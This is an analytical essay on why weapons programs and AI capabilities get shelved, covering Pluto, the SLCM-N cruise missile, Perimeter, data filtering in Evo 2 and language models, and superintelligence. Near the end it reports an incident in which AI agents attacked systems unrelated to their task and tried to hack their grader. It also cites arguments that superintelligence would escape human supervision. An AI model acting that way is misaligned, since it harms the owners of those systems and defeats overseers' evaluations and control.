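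According to a Publishers Weekly review, Fen Hampson similarly concluded in *Unguided Missiles* that even the most controversial weapons usually reach production. His cases included the Trident submarine, the MX, the cruise missile, the B-1 bomber and the Abrams tank, all of which were produced. The conclusion depends on the cases chosen, since programs look hard to stop in a study of weapons that governments bought and easy to stop in a study of Pluto and Sundial.

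Multiple warheads are a better test because their original mission shrank during deployment. A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads, known as MIRVs, can strike several places. A main argument for them was that they would overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The United States began deploying them in 1970. In 1972 the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors per site. Neither side could still hope to stop a large attack, yet the United States kept installing multiple warheads through the mid-1970s, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own. Another 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

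Supporters of multiple warheads had a second mission ready. Several warheads on one missile could cover more targets than a single large one, just as ten 10-megaton bombs would destroy more than one 100-megaton bomb, so the calculation that counted against the giant bomb favored multiple warheads. American planners could also say that the treaty might fail and that the Soviet Union might then expand its defenses. Multiple warheads therefore still had a use, and they are evidence that a program with money, contracts and a place on existing missiles can lose a principal justification and continue on the others. Pluto, by contrast, had no secondary mission that ballistic missiles could not perform.

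### The sea-launched cruise missile

The United States is still arguing over whether it needs a nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile. As the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025) recounts, the Navy deployed a nuclear-armed Tomahawk cruise missile in the mid-1980s. President George H. W. Bush withdrew it from ships and submarines after the Cold War, and the Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire it because it duplicated other weapons. The first Trump administration proposed a successor in 2018. The Biden administration tried to cancel the successor in 2022, calling it "no longer necessary" because the Navy had since deployed a low-yield warhead on its Trident ballistic missiles.

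The missile is meant to give a president a limited nuclear response if Russia, China or North Korea used a small nuclear weapon in a regional war. Supporters say that aircraft take time to prepare and are vulnerable at forward bases, while a submarine armed with cruise missiles could already be nearby. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported it, but Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told Congress that its cost far outweighed the "marginal capability" it would add. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that the missile and its warhead would cost $10 billion through 2032, excluding later production and the cost of storing and operating them.

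Mauroni (2026), in *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, doubts that China would risk a nuclear attack merely because American bombers needed a day or two to respond. Mauroni also expects any limited nuclear war to escalate, a point long disputed in the debate over the neutron bomb. If that is right, a faster limited response would bring little benefit. Supporters of the missile can answer that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes beforehand, but neither side can test this.

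The Biden administration pointed out that each nuclear missile on an attack submarine would take space from conventional weapons and add to the crew's training and maintenance work. The Navy would bear these burdens even if the missile were free, while much of the benefit would go to the president and regional commanders. Whether the Navy would accept a free missile therefore does not settle the matter either.

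Congress funded the missile even though the administration then in office had asked it to drop the weapon. It provided $45 million for the missile and warhead in fiscal year 2023 and $200 million in 2024. Its defense policy act for 2024 ordered the Pentagon to have the weapon operational by 2034, and Congress has since moved the deadline to 2032. A 2025 law added $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for the warhead. In 1964, by contrast, House appropriators refused to continue Pluto without a military requirement.

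The second Trump administration supports the nuclear sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N) but requested no money for it in its fiscal 2027 budget. ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026) reports that the acting Navy secretary told senators in May that the roughly $2 billion already in hand was the right amount for now, and that another request would probably follow in fiscal 2028. Liang and Flatoff's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (2026) notes that the Pentagon planned to spend the $2 billion in one year, although its own breakdown described several years of work and did not add up to $2 billion.

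Committees in both houses wanted to add more money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) lists $175 million for the missile in the House committee's bill. The Senate committee approved $250 million for the missile and another $150 million for the warhead.

By late 2026 the Navy's nuclear-armed cruise missile, SLCM-N, was in prototype development. On September 23 the Navy awarded five agreements for work on the missile and its launch canisters, due by the end of 2027 (Naval Today, *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes*, 2026). Raytheon, one of the companies chosen, said on November 24 that it was moving from early concepts to a more focused design phase (Naval News, *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile*, 2026). As of November 23, Congress had not settled fiscal 2027 spending (Beinart,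 *Coons*, 2026).

Mauroni predicts that the Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections, will cancel the missile. They may do so when the large production costs come due. But Democrats controlled both houses in 2022, when Congress first funded the missile against the wishes of a Democratic president. The Navy has enough money to keep its contractors working for now, and each prototype will give more people a reason to defend the program.

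### Which combinations led to shelving

The clearest pattern in the table is that states that decided against a weapon trusted a substitute and had little fear that a rival would gain an advantage by having the weapon alone. Gnomon, Sundial, Pluto, the American bombs of 50 to 100 megatons and the American radiological weapons all fit. The result could be the same even if a rival had the weapon first, as the Soviet Union did with its 50-megaton bomb, provided officials believed their existing weapons were an adequate answer.

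When rivalry was stronger but a substitute was still available, governments tended to test a weapon without deploying it. The Soviet Union did this with its giant bomb, and China tested the neutron bomb and kept it in reserve. Both got some of the benefit of matching or frightening a rival without paying for a deployed force.

The American neutron bomb is the exception. NATO's other nuclear warheads for use against tanks were poor substitutes because they would have done more damage to the towns NATO was trying to defend. Deploying the neutron bomb in Europe required a host country's consent, which kept it out of Europe but did not stop Reagan from producing it.

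Only the fear that a rival alone would have a fundamentally new weapon overrode all the other factors, and it did so once, in 1950, when it outweighed doubts about the hydrogen bomb's cost, its usability and the lack of any agreed plan for it. The advisory committee had proposed relying on the existing stock of atomic bombs instead, but the Joint Chiefs did not think that was enough. In 1964 nearly the same argument, that smaller bombs would do, prevailed against a proposed larger bomb. The gap between the proposed bomb and existing ones was much smaller by then, since the United States already had a 25-megaton bomb and far more weapons overall.

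A determined sponsor can keep a weapon program going for years without that fear, as happened with the nuclear-powered bomber and the sea-launched cruise missile. The outcome of the cruise missile program will help show whether a sponsor in Congress can also push a weapon into service over the objection that it is redundant.

### How far to trust the pattern

Nine programs are too few to separate factors that usually appeared together. Ballistic missiles made Pluto unnecessary and made its dangers harder to excuse. The Soviet radiological program lost its patrons and its rival in the same few years. Ray borrows a method from Ted Greenwood, a scholar of defense decisions, who recommended tracing how the factors "converged and diverged" in each case. That works well for one program, but it cannot measure how much each factor would have mattered alone. The programs also influenced each other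 and shared people. Teller pushed both the hydrogen bomb and Sundial, and Livermore designed Pluto's reactor.

The cases are also a biased sample, because most were included because governments shelved them. Adding multiple warheads and Farrell's programs reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The United States is also overrepresented. Its laboratories could start work without orders from the top, and it has released more of its records, so historians can find more abandoned American ideas. A Soviet project that officials stifled at the start may have left nothing to find. The number of dropped American weapons therefore doesn't show that Washington was more restrained than Moscow.

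Some of the abandoned weapons in the table may have had missions that nobody had time to discover. If Truman had rejected the hydrogen bomb in 1950, it would look like a typical weapon without a mission, with a disputed cost, few suitable targets, no agreed use and a large stock of atomic bombs to do the job instead. Historians would probably cite it as proof that states drop such weapons, without knowing that missiles would have given it an important role.

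Secrecy has left gaps in the record, such as why Gnomon was never tested, and it is too easy to fill them with guesses. The entries under "who decided" are therefore more reliable than any explanation of the decisions.

The entries in the last column can change. Russia revived the idea of a nuclear-powered cruise missile half a century after the United States dropped Pluto. The United States deployed its sea-launched missile, put it in storage and then retired it, and a new one was proposed eight years after the decision to retire the old one. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), the Senate committee bill that would fund the new missile would also authorize two more theater-range nuclear weapons, one launched from the surface and one from the air. Bush had ordered the elimination of the Army's short-range nuclear weapons 35 years earlier.

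## Has any AI capability been left undeveloped for want of a mission?

Governments and companies have held back several AI capabilities, but hardly ever for lack of a use. More often they feared what other people would do with the capability, or doubted that it would work reliably. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, keeps a list called *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which collects technologies that people did not pursue despite a strong incentive. The group looked closely at geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect vaccine volunteers. The only entry about AI is "AI winters," the periods when funding for the field fell sharply, and the group had not investigated it when it last changed the list in 2023, before most of the cases below. By design, the list leaves out technologies that nobody had a reason to want.

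The best candidate for an AI capability without a usable mission is the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

### Authority to launch

President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

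Neither side gave up anything it was known to want. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Sullivan told reporters the statement did not come from concern that either country was about to hand its weapons over to AI. He called human control "a good place to start." Joe Wang, a former State Department official, had already told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit," and that even "the craziest dictator" could probably accept this one.

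A month after the Lima meeting, Congress wrote a similar principle into the defense law for fiscal year 2025. In a statement of policy with no penalty attached, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same section, Congress welcomed the use of AI in early warning networks, communications and planning. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning.

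A president could therefore order a launch because of a warning from an AI system without anyone involved breaking the law. The Biden administration's position went further, according to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), and held that a human should stay in the loop for informing decisions on nuclear use as well as for executing them.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the fullest case that nobody wants to give AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It argues that political leaders would never give away the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders would be the least willing. In China, the power to order a launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. It also argues that armed forces don't need such a system, because they want AI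 to find targets that move and hide, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for a system to make nuclear decisions.

Those requests record what an army asked its suppliers for, so they are better evidence than the 2024 statement, which records what a leader told a foreign president. But a project this sensitive might never appear in a published request. In Lima, the two presidents endorsed human control without saying how much of the analysis a machine could do before a human decided. AI Frontiers therefore reads their statement too generously as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to start a launch.

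Anyone who did see a use for such a system would also have had to accept the danger. In crises that researchers at King's College London simulated, language models used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. An opponent might also be able to manipulate the system's inputs, and there are no records of nuclear wars for it to learn from.

A few people have nonetheless proposed a mission for AI in nuclear command and control. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear strategy, argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that faster Russian and Chinese weapons might leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested an AI-based system with responses decided in advance. General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said the next month that he strongly supported military AI but would pause in one area, nuclear command and control. The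 time pressure remains, and AI Frontiers estimates that maneuvering hypersonic missiles can cut decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than 10.

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal had a target, a means of delivery and the intended effect of certain retaliation, but no decision-maker wanted that effect if it meant giving up control. The United States also had a substitute in its missile submarines and airborne command posts, which exist so that it can retaliate after a surprise attack. A country less confident that its surviving forces could retaliate might decide differently, as the Soviet Union did.

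### Perimeter

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could destroy Moscow within minutes and kill them before they gave any order. They responded with Perimeter, a system that went into service in January 1985 and that David Hoffman describes in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If there were signs that nuclear weapons had hit the country and contact with the high command had been lost, a few duty officers in a protected bunker would receive the power to launch.

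According to Hoffman, Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep people in the last step. They were willing to let a machine detect that the leadership was gone, but not to let it launch, because a mistake could end the world. Much of this account depends on the recollections of people who worked on the system, so the reasons for the decision are less certain than the decision itself.

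Although Perimeter was not AI in the modern sense, it is evidence against the argument that no leader would ever let a machine into the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders who guard their power while alive may still want to ensure revenge after their deaths. Perimeter gave them that assurance without taking away any authority they could still have used.

Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, told *Wired* in 2009 that it was meant to calm the hotheads. A leader who received an uncertain warning could afford to wait, knowing that retaliation would follow anyway. Herman Kahn's doomsday machine would have needed publicity to deter anyone, but the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and most Americans could first read about it in 1993, when the nuclear expert Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times*.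 The secrecy suggests that its makers valued it more as reassurance for Soviet leaders than as a deterrent. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

Russia was not a party to the 2024 statement, but the partly automatic system would arguably have satisfied it, because a human still gives the final order.

### A missile that chose its own ship

The United States once put an autonomous weapon into service and then withdrew it. In the 1980s the Navy deployed a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile for attacking Soviet warships far beyond the horizon. A warship could move a long way while the missile was in the air, so the missile would search the area, identify a target and attack it, and the crew that fired it could not check whether the target was the right one.

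Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that naval officers were reluctant to fire an expensive missile without knowing exactly where the enemy ship was. They also worried that it would find a merchant or neutral ship in the same waters instead. The Navy never fired the missile in combat and took it out of service in the early 1990s.

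A Navy test in 1988 showed this risk. A Harpoon, a shorter-range anti-ship missile, struck an Indian freighter that had strayed into the test area. The missile carried no warhead, but a member of the freighter's crew died. John Markoff recounted the accident in the *New York Times* in 2014.

The anti-ship Tomahawk had a clear mission, and the officers meant to use it agreed on what that was. It failed because it was hard to use, as did weapons whose effects a commander could not confine. The Soviet collapse then removed most of the ships it was built to sink, so the Navy lost little by abandoning it. It is hard to say whether doubts about using it would have been enough to make the Navy give it up.

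Both problems were temporary. Since 2018 the American armed forces have fielded a new long-range anti-ship missile that is much better at telling ships apart, and the Chinese navy has given them a reason to want one. Israel had meanwhile built and exported the Harpy, a drone that loiters and attacks radar transmitters without further orders. Because an air-defense radar can be detected by its transmissions, the Harpy is less likely to hit the wrong target than a missile looking for one ship among many was.

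### The demand for autonomous weapons

Armed forces now want more autonomy in their weapons, and war has increased the demand. The American military used AI more extensively in the Iran war of 2026 than in any earlier conflict, according to the South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet*. Palantir's Maven system analyzed data from many sources and recommended possible operations. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, by AI Frontiers' count. Software that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, but when it finds targets faster than officers can review them, review slows the operation and commanders have a reason to require less of it.

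The Chinese military's requests for proposals show a lack of interest in using AI for nuclear decisions, but it wants AI for much else, including coordinating drone swarms and linking sensors and weapons across land, sea, air and space. In the American defense law that protects human control over nuclear launches, Congress also asked for a report on whether to set up centers for AI-enabled weapons (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D*, 2024).

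The Pentagon has since begun setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programs, *DefenseScoop* reported in December 2026. According to the report, an internal memo of November 30 set a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. Pluto was canceled because it had no military requirement, but the new command will have officers whose job is to write such requirements for autonomous systems and defend them in the budget.

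Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent used the term "SI," for "super intelligence," which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

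The two formulas are very different. A rule about any military decision would apply to a drone that picks its own target, while a rule about major military actions would allow it if a human had ordered the operation. Bessent also said that no major operation should start "without a human being involved," a condition a general could meet by approving an attack and leaving the rest to machines.

Neither formula is in writing, and *Voice of America* reported that the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that the official Chinese account had only one line on the AI talks, which called on the two countries to keep AI "always under human control," and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any. She considered Bessent's version the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

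In 2024 the two governments had put a promise about nuclear launches in writing. Little cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, until they agreed in 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The contrast between the two promises is what one would expect if missions matter. Leaders could easily write down a promise about a capability that neither army had asked for, whereas a written limit on autonomous weapons would have bound programs that both armies were paying for. Other explanations are possible, since Biden's officials and Trump's negotiate differently, and an informal understanding may be a first step towards a written one.

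The wider negotiations show the same reluctance. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries declined to join a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, although the Chinese delegate called for weapons to remain under human control. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *The Science Diplomat* reported that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The new rules would cover weapons that several armies are buying, whereas diplomats never finished a treaty even on radiological weapons, which no army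 had in service.

### Leaving things out of the training data

Companies and laboratories decide most questions about AI capabilities without a treaty, sometimes before a model exists. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center in California, released a biology model called Evo 2 in February 2025. Researchers can use it, for example, to estimate whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to cause disease. Its developers trained it on the DNA of more than 100,000 species but left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, because they did not want to help anyone make a dangerous virus.

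Garyk Brixi and colleagues, who built Evo 2, reported in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model performed badly on the viruses they had excluded from its training data, as they intended, and well on most other tasks. Vaccine researchers could use a model that performed well on human viruses, so Evo 2 does not lack this ability for want of a mission.

Arc published the model for anyone to download and adapt. In November 2025 James Black and colleagues reported in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training could restore some of the ability the model lacked because of the data left out of its original training. Leaving out the data made misuse harder, but the developers could not stop people who downloaded the model from training it further.

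*Deep Ignorance*, a study of language models from the same year by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, found a more durable result. The researchers trained several models from scratch, some of them on text from which they had filtered material related to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering added less than one percent to the computing needed for training. When the researchers tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the gap lasted more than ten times as long as it did with existing safeguards, which developers add after training.

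The study has two important limits. Its models were small compared with commercial ones, and a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. The study tested knowledge of a subject in text, while Black and colleagues tested predictions about genomes, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Commercial developers have begun to do the same. OpenAI said it filtered some data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats when training the open models it released in August 2025. That month, Anthropic reported an experiment in which filtering reduced a model's above-chance score on questions about such weapons by a third and left its ordinary abilities roughly unchanged. Many other developers do not filter out such data, so models with this knowledge remain available.

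All of these developers acted out of concern about danger, but the lack of a strong mission for these capabilities made them easier to give up. Very few paying customers need detailed knowledge of biological weapons, so a company that removes it from its models loses almost no business. The vaccine researchers who would miss the viruses excluded from Evo 2 are also a small group.

Hacking skills have many more buyers, including companies that defend against hackers. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot probably feared misuse or damage to its reputation, since Bessent was complaining that month about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Its competitors can still sell the capabilities it removed.

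### The face search that Google kept back

In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that the company had built a face recognition tool and decided not to release it. He worried that people could use it "in a very bad way," and mentioned combining face recognition with mobile phone tracking. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had ever built and then stopped for such a reason. He expected some other company to release a similar tool.

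Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* revealed in January 2020 that a small company called Clearview AI had collected more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of the same person, with links to where they had appeared. The company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the service within a year. A website called PimEyes offered a similar search to the public.

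Hill later reported that Facebook had also built a tool that could name strangers and kept it inside the company. The largest firms had the most photographs and the best engineers, but both held back. A scandal over face recognition could have cost their profitable businesses more than the product would have earned, while Clearview had no other business to lose.

Google's refusal may have delayed the product by some years, but a search engine for strangers' faces might not have worked well much sooner than it did. Face recognition was much less accurate in 2011 than it became after 2014, when developers began to use larger neural networks. Google also kept using face recognition in ways it found acceptable. Since 2015 its photo service has grouped pictures of the same person for the user who owns them.

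Laws have done more than Google's example to limit Clearview. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law and agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States. It can still sell to the police, who were its best customers. The product always had uses, so Google's restraint did little beyond determining who would sell it.

### AI that seems conscious

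In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, tried to stop companies from fully developing AI that gives every outward sign of being conscious, whether or not it is. He saw no evidence that any existing system was conscious, but he thought developers could produce a convincing imitation within two or three years by combining abilities that already existed or soon would: fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims about its own experiences, and the freedom to set goals and act on them.

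Suleyman feared that many people would believe the imitation, that some would campaign for AI systems to have rights or even citizenship, and that others would become unhealthily attached to them. He wanted companies to agree not to claim or encourage the idea that their systems are conscious, and to design AI that always presents itself as AI. He thought seemingly conscious AI would appear only if somebody deliberately put the pieces together.

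Suleyman's argument against building AI that seems conscious comes closer than the other commercial cases to an argument about missions. He held that AI can be useful without seeming conscious, so the appearance adds risk without helping anyone get work done. But people do want AI that seems conscious. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI had already attracted millions of users to chatbots that act as friends or partners, and many of those users come for the sense that there is a mind on the other side.

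Most of the ingredients are also useful on their own. A good memory and a pleasant manner make an assistant better, so developers will keep improving them, much as shared research kept China's neutron bomb program going. Only the claims about inner experience are easy to leave out without affecting the rest.

Some researchers object to the proposal because, if an AI system ever did become conscious, a rule that it must not appear so would hide the evidence. Anthropic had started a research program on the welfare of its models a few months earlier. Suleyman called that kind of work premature and dangerous because he thought it would strengthen the delusion he was worried about.

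Suleyman can decide what Microsoft builds. In October 2025 he said that the company would not offer chatbots for erotica, but that other companies would. No industry agreement on seemingly conscious AI followed his essay.

### How many lacked a mission?

| Capability | Who decided | Stage | Main reason for holding back | Did others build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority over nuclear launch | US and Chinese leaders, Congress | Before any known project | No use that leaders wanted, and danger | No known case |
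| Fully automatic Perimeter | Soviet officials | Planning | Danger | No known case |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | US Navy | After about a decade in service | Doubts that it would hit the right ship | Yes, newer missiles |
| Viruses in Evo 2 | Arc Institute | Before training | Danger | In part, through further training |
| Weapons knowledge in language models | Researchers and some companies | Before training | Danger | Yes, in unfiltered models |
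| Face search | Google | Built, not released | Danger | Yes, Clearview and PimEyes |
| AI that seems conscious | Nobody yet | Proposal | Danger | In part, in companion chatbots |

Of these seven capabilities, only AI authority over nuclear launch has gone undeveloped largely because nobody in power wanted it. Even without that, the danger would probably have been reason enough not to develop it, and no government is known to have had a project to cancel. Nobody gave up any of the other six for lack of a mission, and cost was not the main reason in any of these cases.

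Any count of capabilities left undeveloped depends on what becomes public. A company may earn some credit for announcing that it dropped an idea because it was dangerous, but it has no reason to announce that it dropped one because no customer wanted it. Developers rarely publish enough for an outsider to check. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that the developer had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent. Companies also have no equivalent of the military requirement, so one may decide that a capability has no use without leaving a record.

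Some harmless AI capabilities have been dropped for want of a mission. Google's DeepMind laboratory retired its Go program, AlphaGo, from competition in 2017 after it beat the world's best player. OpenAI did the same in 2019 with a system that had just defeated the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Neither program had customers, and each owner got most of the benefit from one public victory, as Khrushchev did from a single explosion. OpenAI said it would use what it had learned from the game in its later work.

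## Could general-purpose AI be held back in the same way?

AlphaGo and OpenAI's Dota 2 player each played one game, so their owners could retire them without giving up anything else. The leading companies now train general-purpose models on broad data, and these models can do many tasks nobody specified in advance. A model that can repair a customer's software may also be able to break into someone else's, and a company that wants to remove the harmful ability must avoid damaging the product it sells.

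### The argument from history

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay uses historical cases to argue against the common belief that competition will push states and companies to build any powerful technology, however dangerous. By his account, Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years, and for centuries nobody pursued mechanized sawmills in England because people wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early version of the internet. In AI, the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas also suspects that neural networks, the basis of current AI, arrived decades late because early funding and attention went to a rival approach.

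These cases ended the same way for different reasons, as Maas acknowledges. Sometimes officials thought a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had, and sometimes political infighting stopped it. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only a few cases. He still concludes that states and companies have held back more than their interests alone would predict, and more than people at the time expected.

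Projects with large budgets and staffs leave records, so the cases missing from Maas's list are probably ideas that someone dropped early, before spending much money. AI companies have very large budgets and staffs, so the missing cases probably have little bearing on them.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases in which someone passed up a large gain because of harm to other people, so Sundial and the American radiological weapons would not qualify.

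AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the group's three case studies. Geoengineering, deliberately cooling the planet to offset global warming, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research on it. Safety rules in the United States made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

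AI Impacts thinks social norms, especially when regulators enforce them, explain much of this. It says the main weakness in its evidence is that the people who would have had to act could not have kept most of the gains. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no utility can charge for, and a vaccine maker would not have sold many more doses by finishing two months earlier. An AI company can charge for what its models do, so it faces a stronger temptation to go ahead than anyone in the three cases did.

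The norm against geoengineering also worked under unusual conditions. It kept a small group of scientists away from a new subject, and it weakened once the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI, by contrast, already has a huge body of research and many people whose careers depend on it.

### What made restraint easier

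Maas thought AI would be harder to give up than earlier projects that made no money during development, had a single owner or provoked public aversion.

Livermore's work on the Gnomon hydrogen bomb earned nothing before a finished weapon existed, so the laboratory lost a project but no income when the work stopped. AI companies sell each model while they work on the next one. A company that stops halfway loses revenue at once, and its investors lose the growth they paid for.

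Ownership of AI is also more scattered. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission controlled all American work on nuclear weapons, and a President could end a project with one decision. Several American and several Chinese companies now build advanced models, and none of them can stop the others.

Public aversion is the condition that has changed most since Maas wrote in 2022. *DealBook AI panel* (Constantin, 2026), a conference report, describes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, saying in November 2026 that the American midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. Hendrycks was arguing for a pause at the conference, so he had reason to emphasize this. European governments could refuse to host the neutron bomb. Voters can elect people who would regulate AI, but they have no equally direct way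 to refuse a model that a company trains in its own data center.

### Abilities nobody ordered

At several stages of a bomb's development, someone has to agree to continue. An officer writes a requirement, a committee approves money in a budget line that names the weapon, and eventually a crew tests it. House appropriators could end Pluto because it had its own budget line.

Developers build a general-purpose model differently. They first train it to predict enormous amounts of text and computer code, which gives it broad knowledge and some ability to reason. They then train it on tasks that customers pay for, such as programming, and reward it for right answers. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it, so training for the paid work also improves the harmful ability. Finally, the developers test the model to find out what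 it can do. No one has to write a requirement for the harmful ability or ask for money to develop it.

The best example so far comes from a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on December 5, 2026. Researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to move their own systems to newer encryption standards, which the findings do not affect, by the first half of 2027.

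Both companies made the discovery by deliberately testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. They did not say whether they had also trained the models for this work, so some of the ability may have been intended. But they reached similar results separately, with models they were presumably building for many other purposes, as one would expect if the ability comes with general progress in mathematics and programming.

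A weapons test shows whether something the government ordered works, but these companies learned from their tests that they already had the ability. Cost also has a different effect, because a developer pays little or nothing for an ability that arises as a by-product but has to spend money to remove it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes the same point about abilities that could upset the balance of power, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Guaranteeing that a model lacked these abilities would mean actively removing or suppressing them. Doing this for one model would not be enough, because a model with no obviously dangerous ability could still contribute to research that leads to a weapon, or help build a successor that has the missing ability.

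Filtering the training data, which some companies already do for biological weapons, works best when the knowledge has little to do with anything customers want. Codebreaking is much harder to filter out because it is closely tied to mathematics and programming, skills that developers are trying to improve.

Models can also develop behavior that nobody asked for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he writes that similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

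### Does superintelligence have a usable mission?

Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it.

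Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the institute, argued more fully the same year in *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of giving it to the people who built them, partly because they would act too fast and in ways too complex for people to supervise. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the question for many years, expects smarter-than-human AI to cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade.

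If Aguirre is right that nobody could direct a superintelligence, it would have no use as a weapon, because decision-makers could not make it produce the effects they want. Herman Kahn rejected his Doomsday Machine for a similar reason.

AI developers list several uses for their technology. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that AI was already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases, making new businesses possible and strengthening national security. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth.

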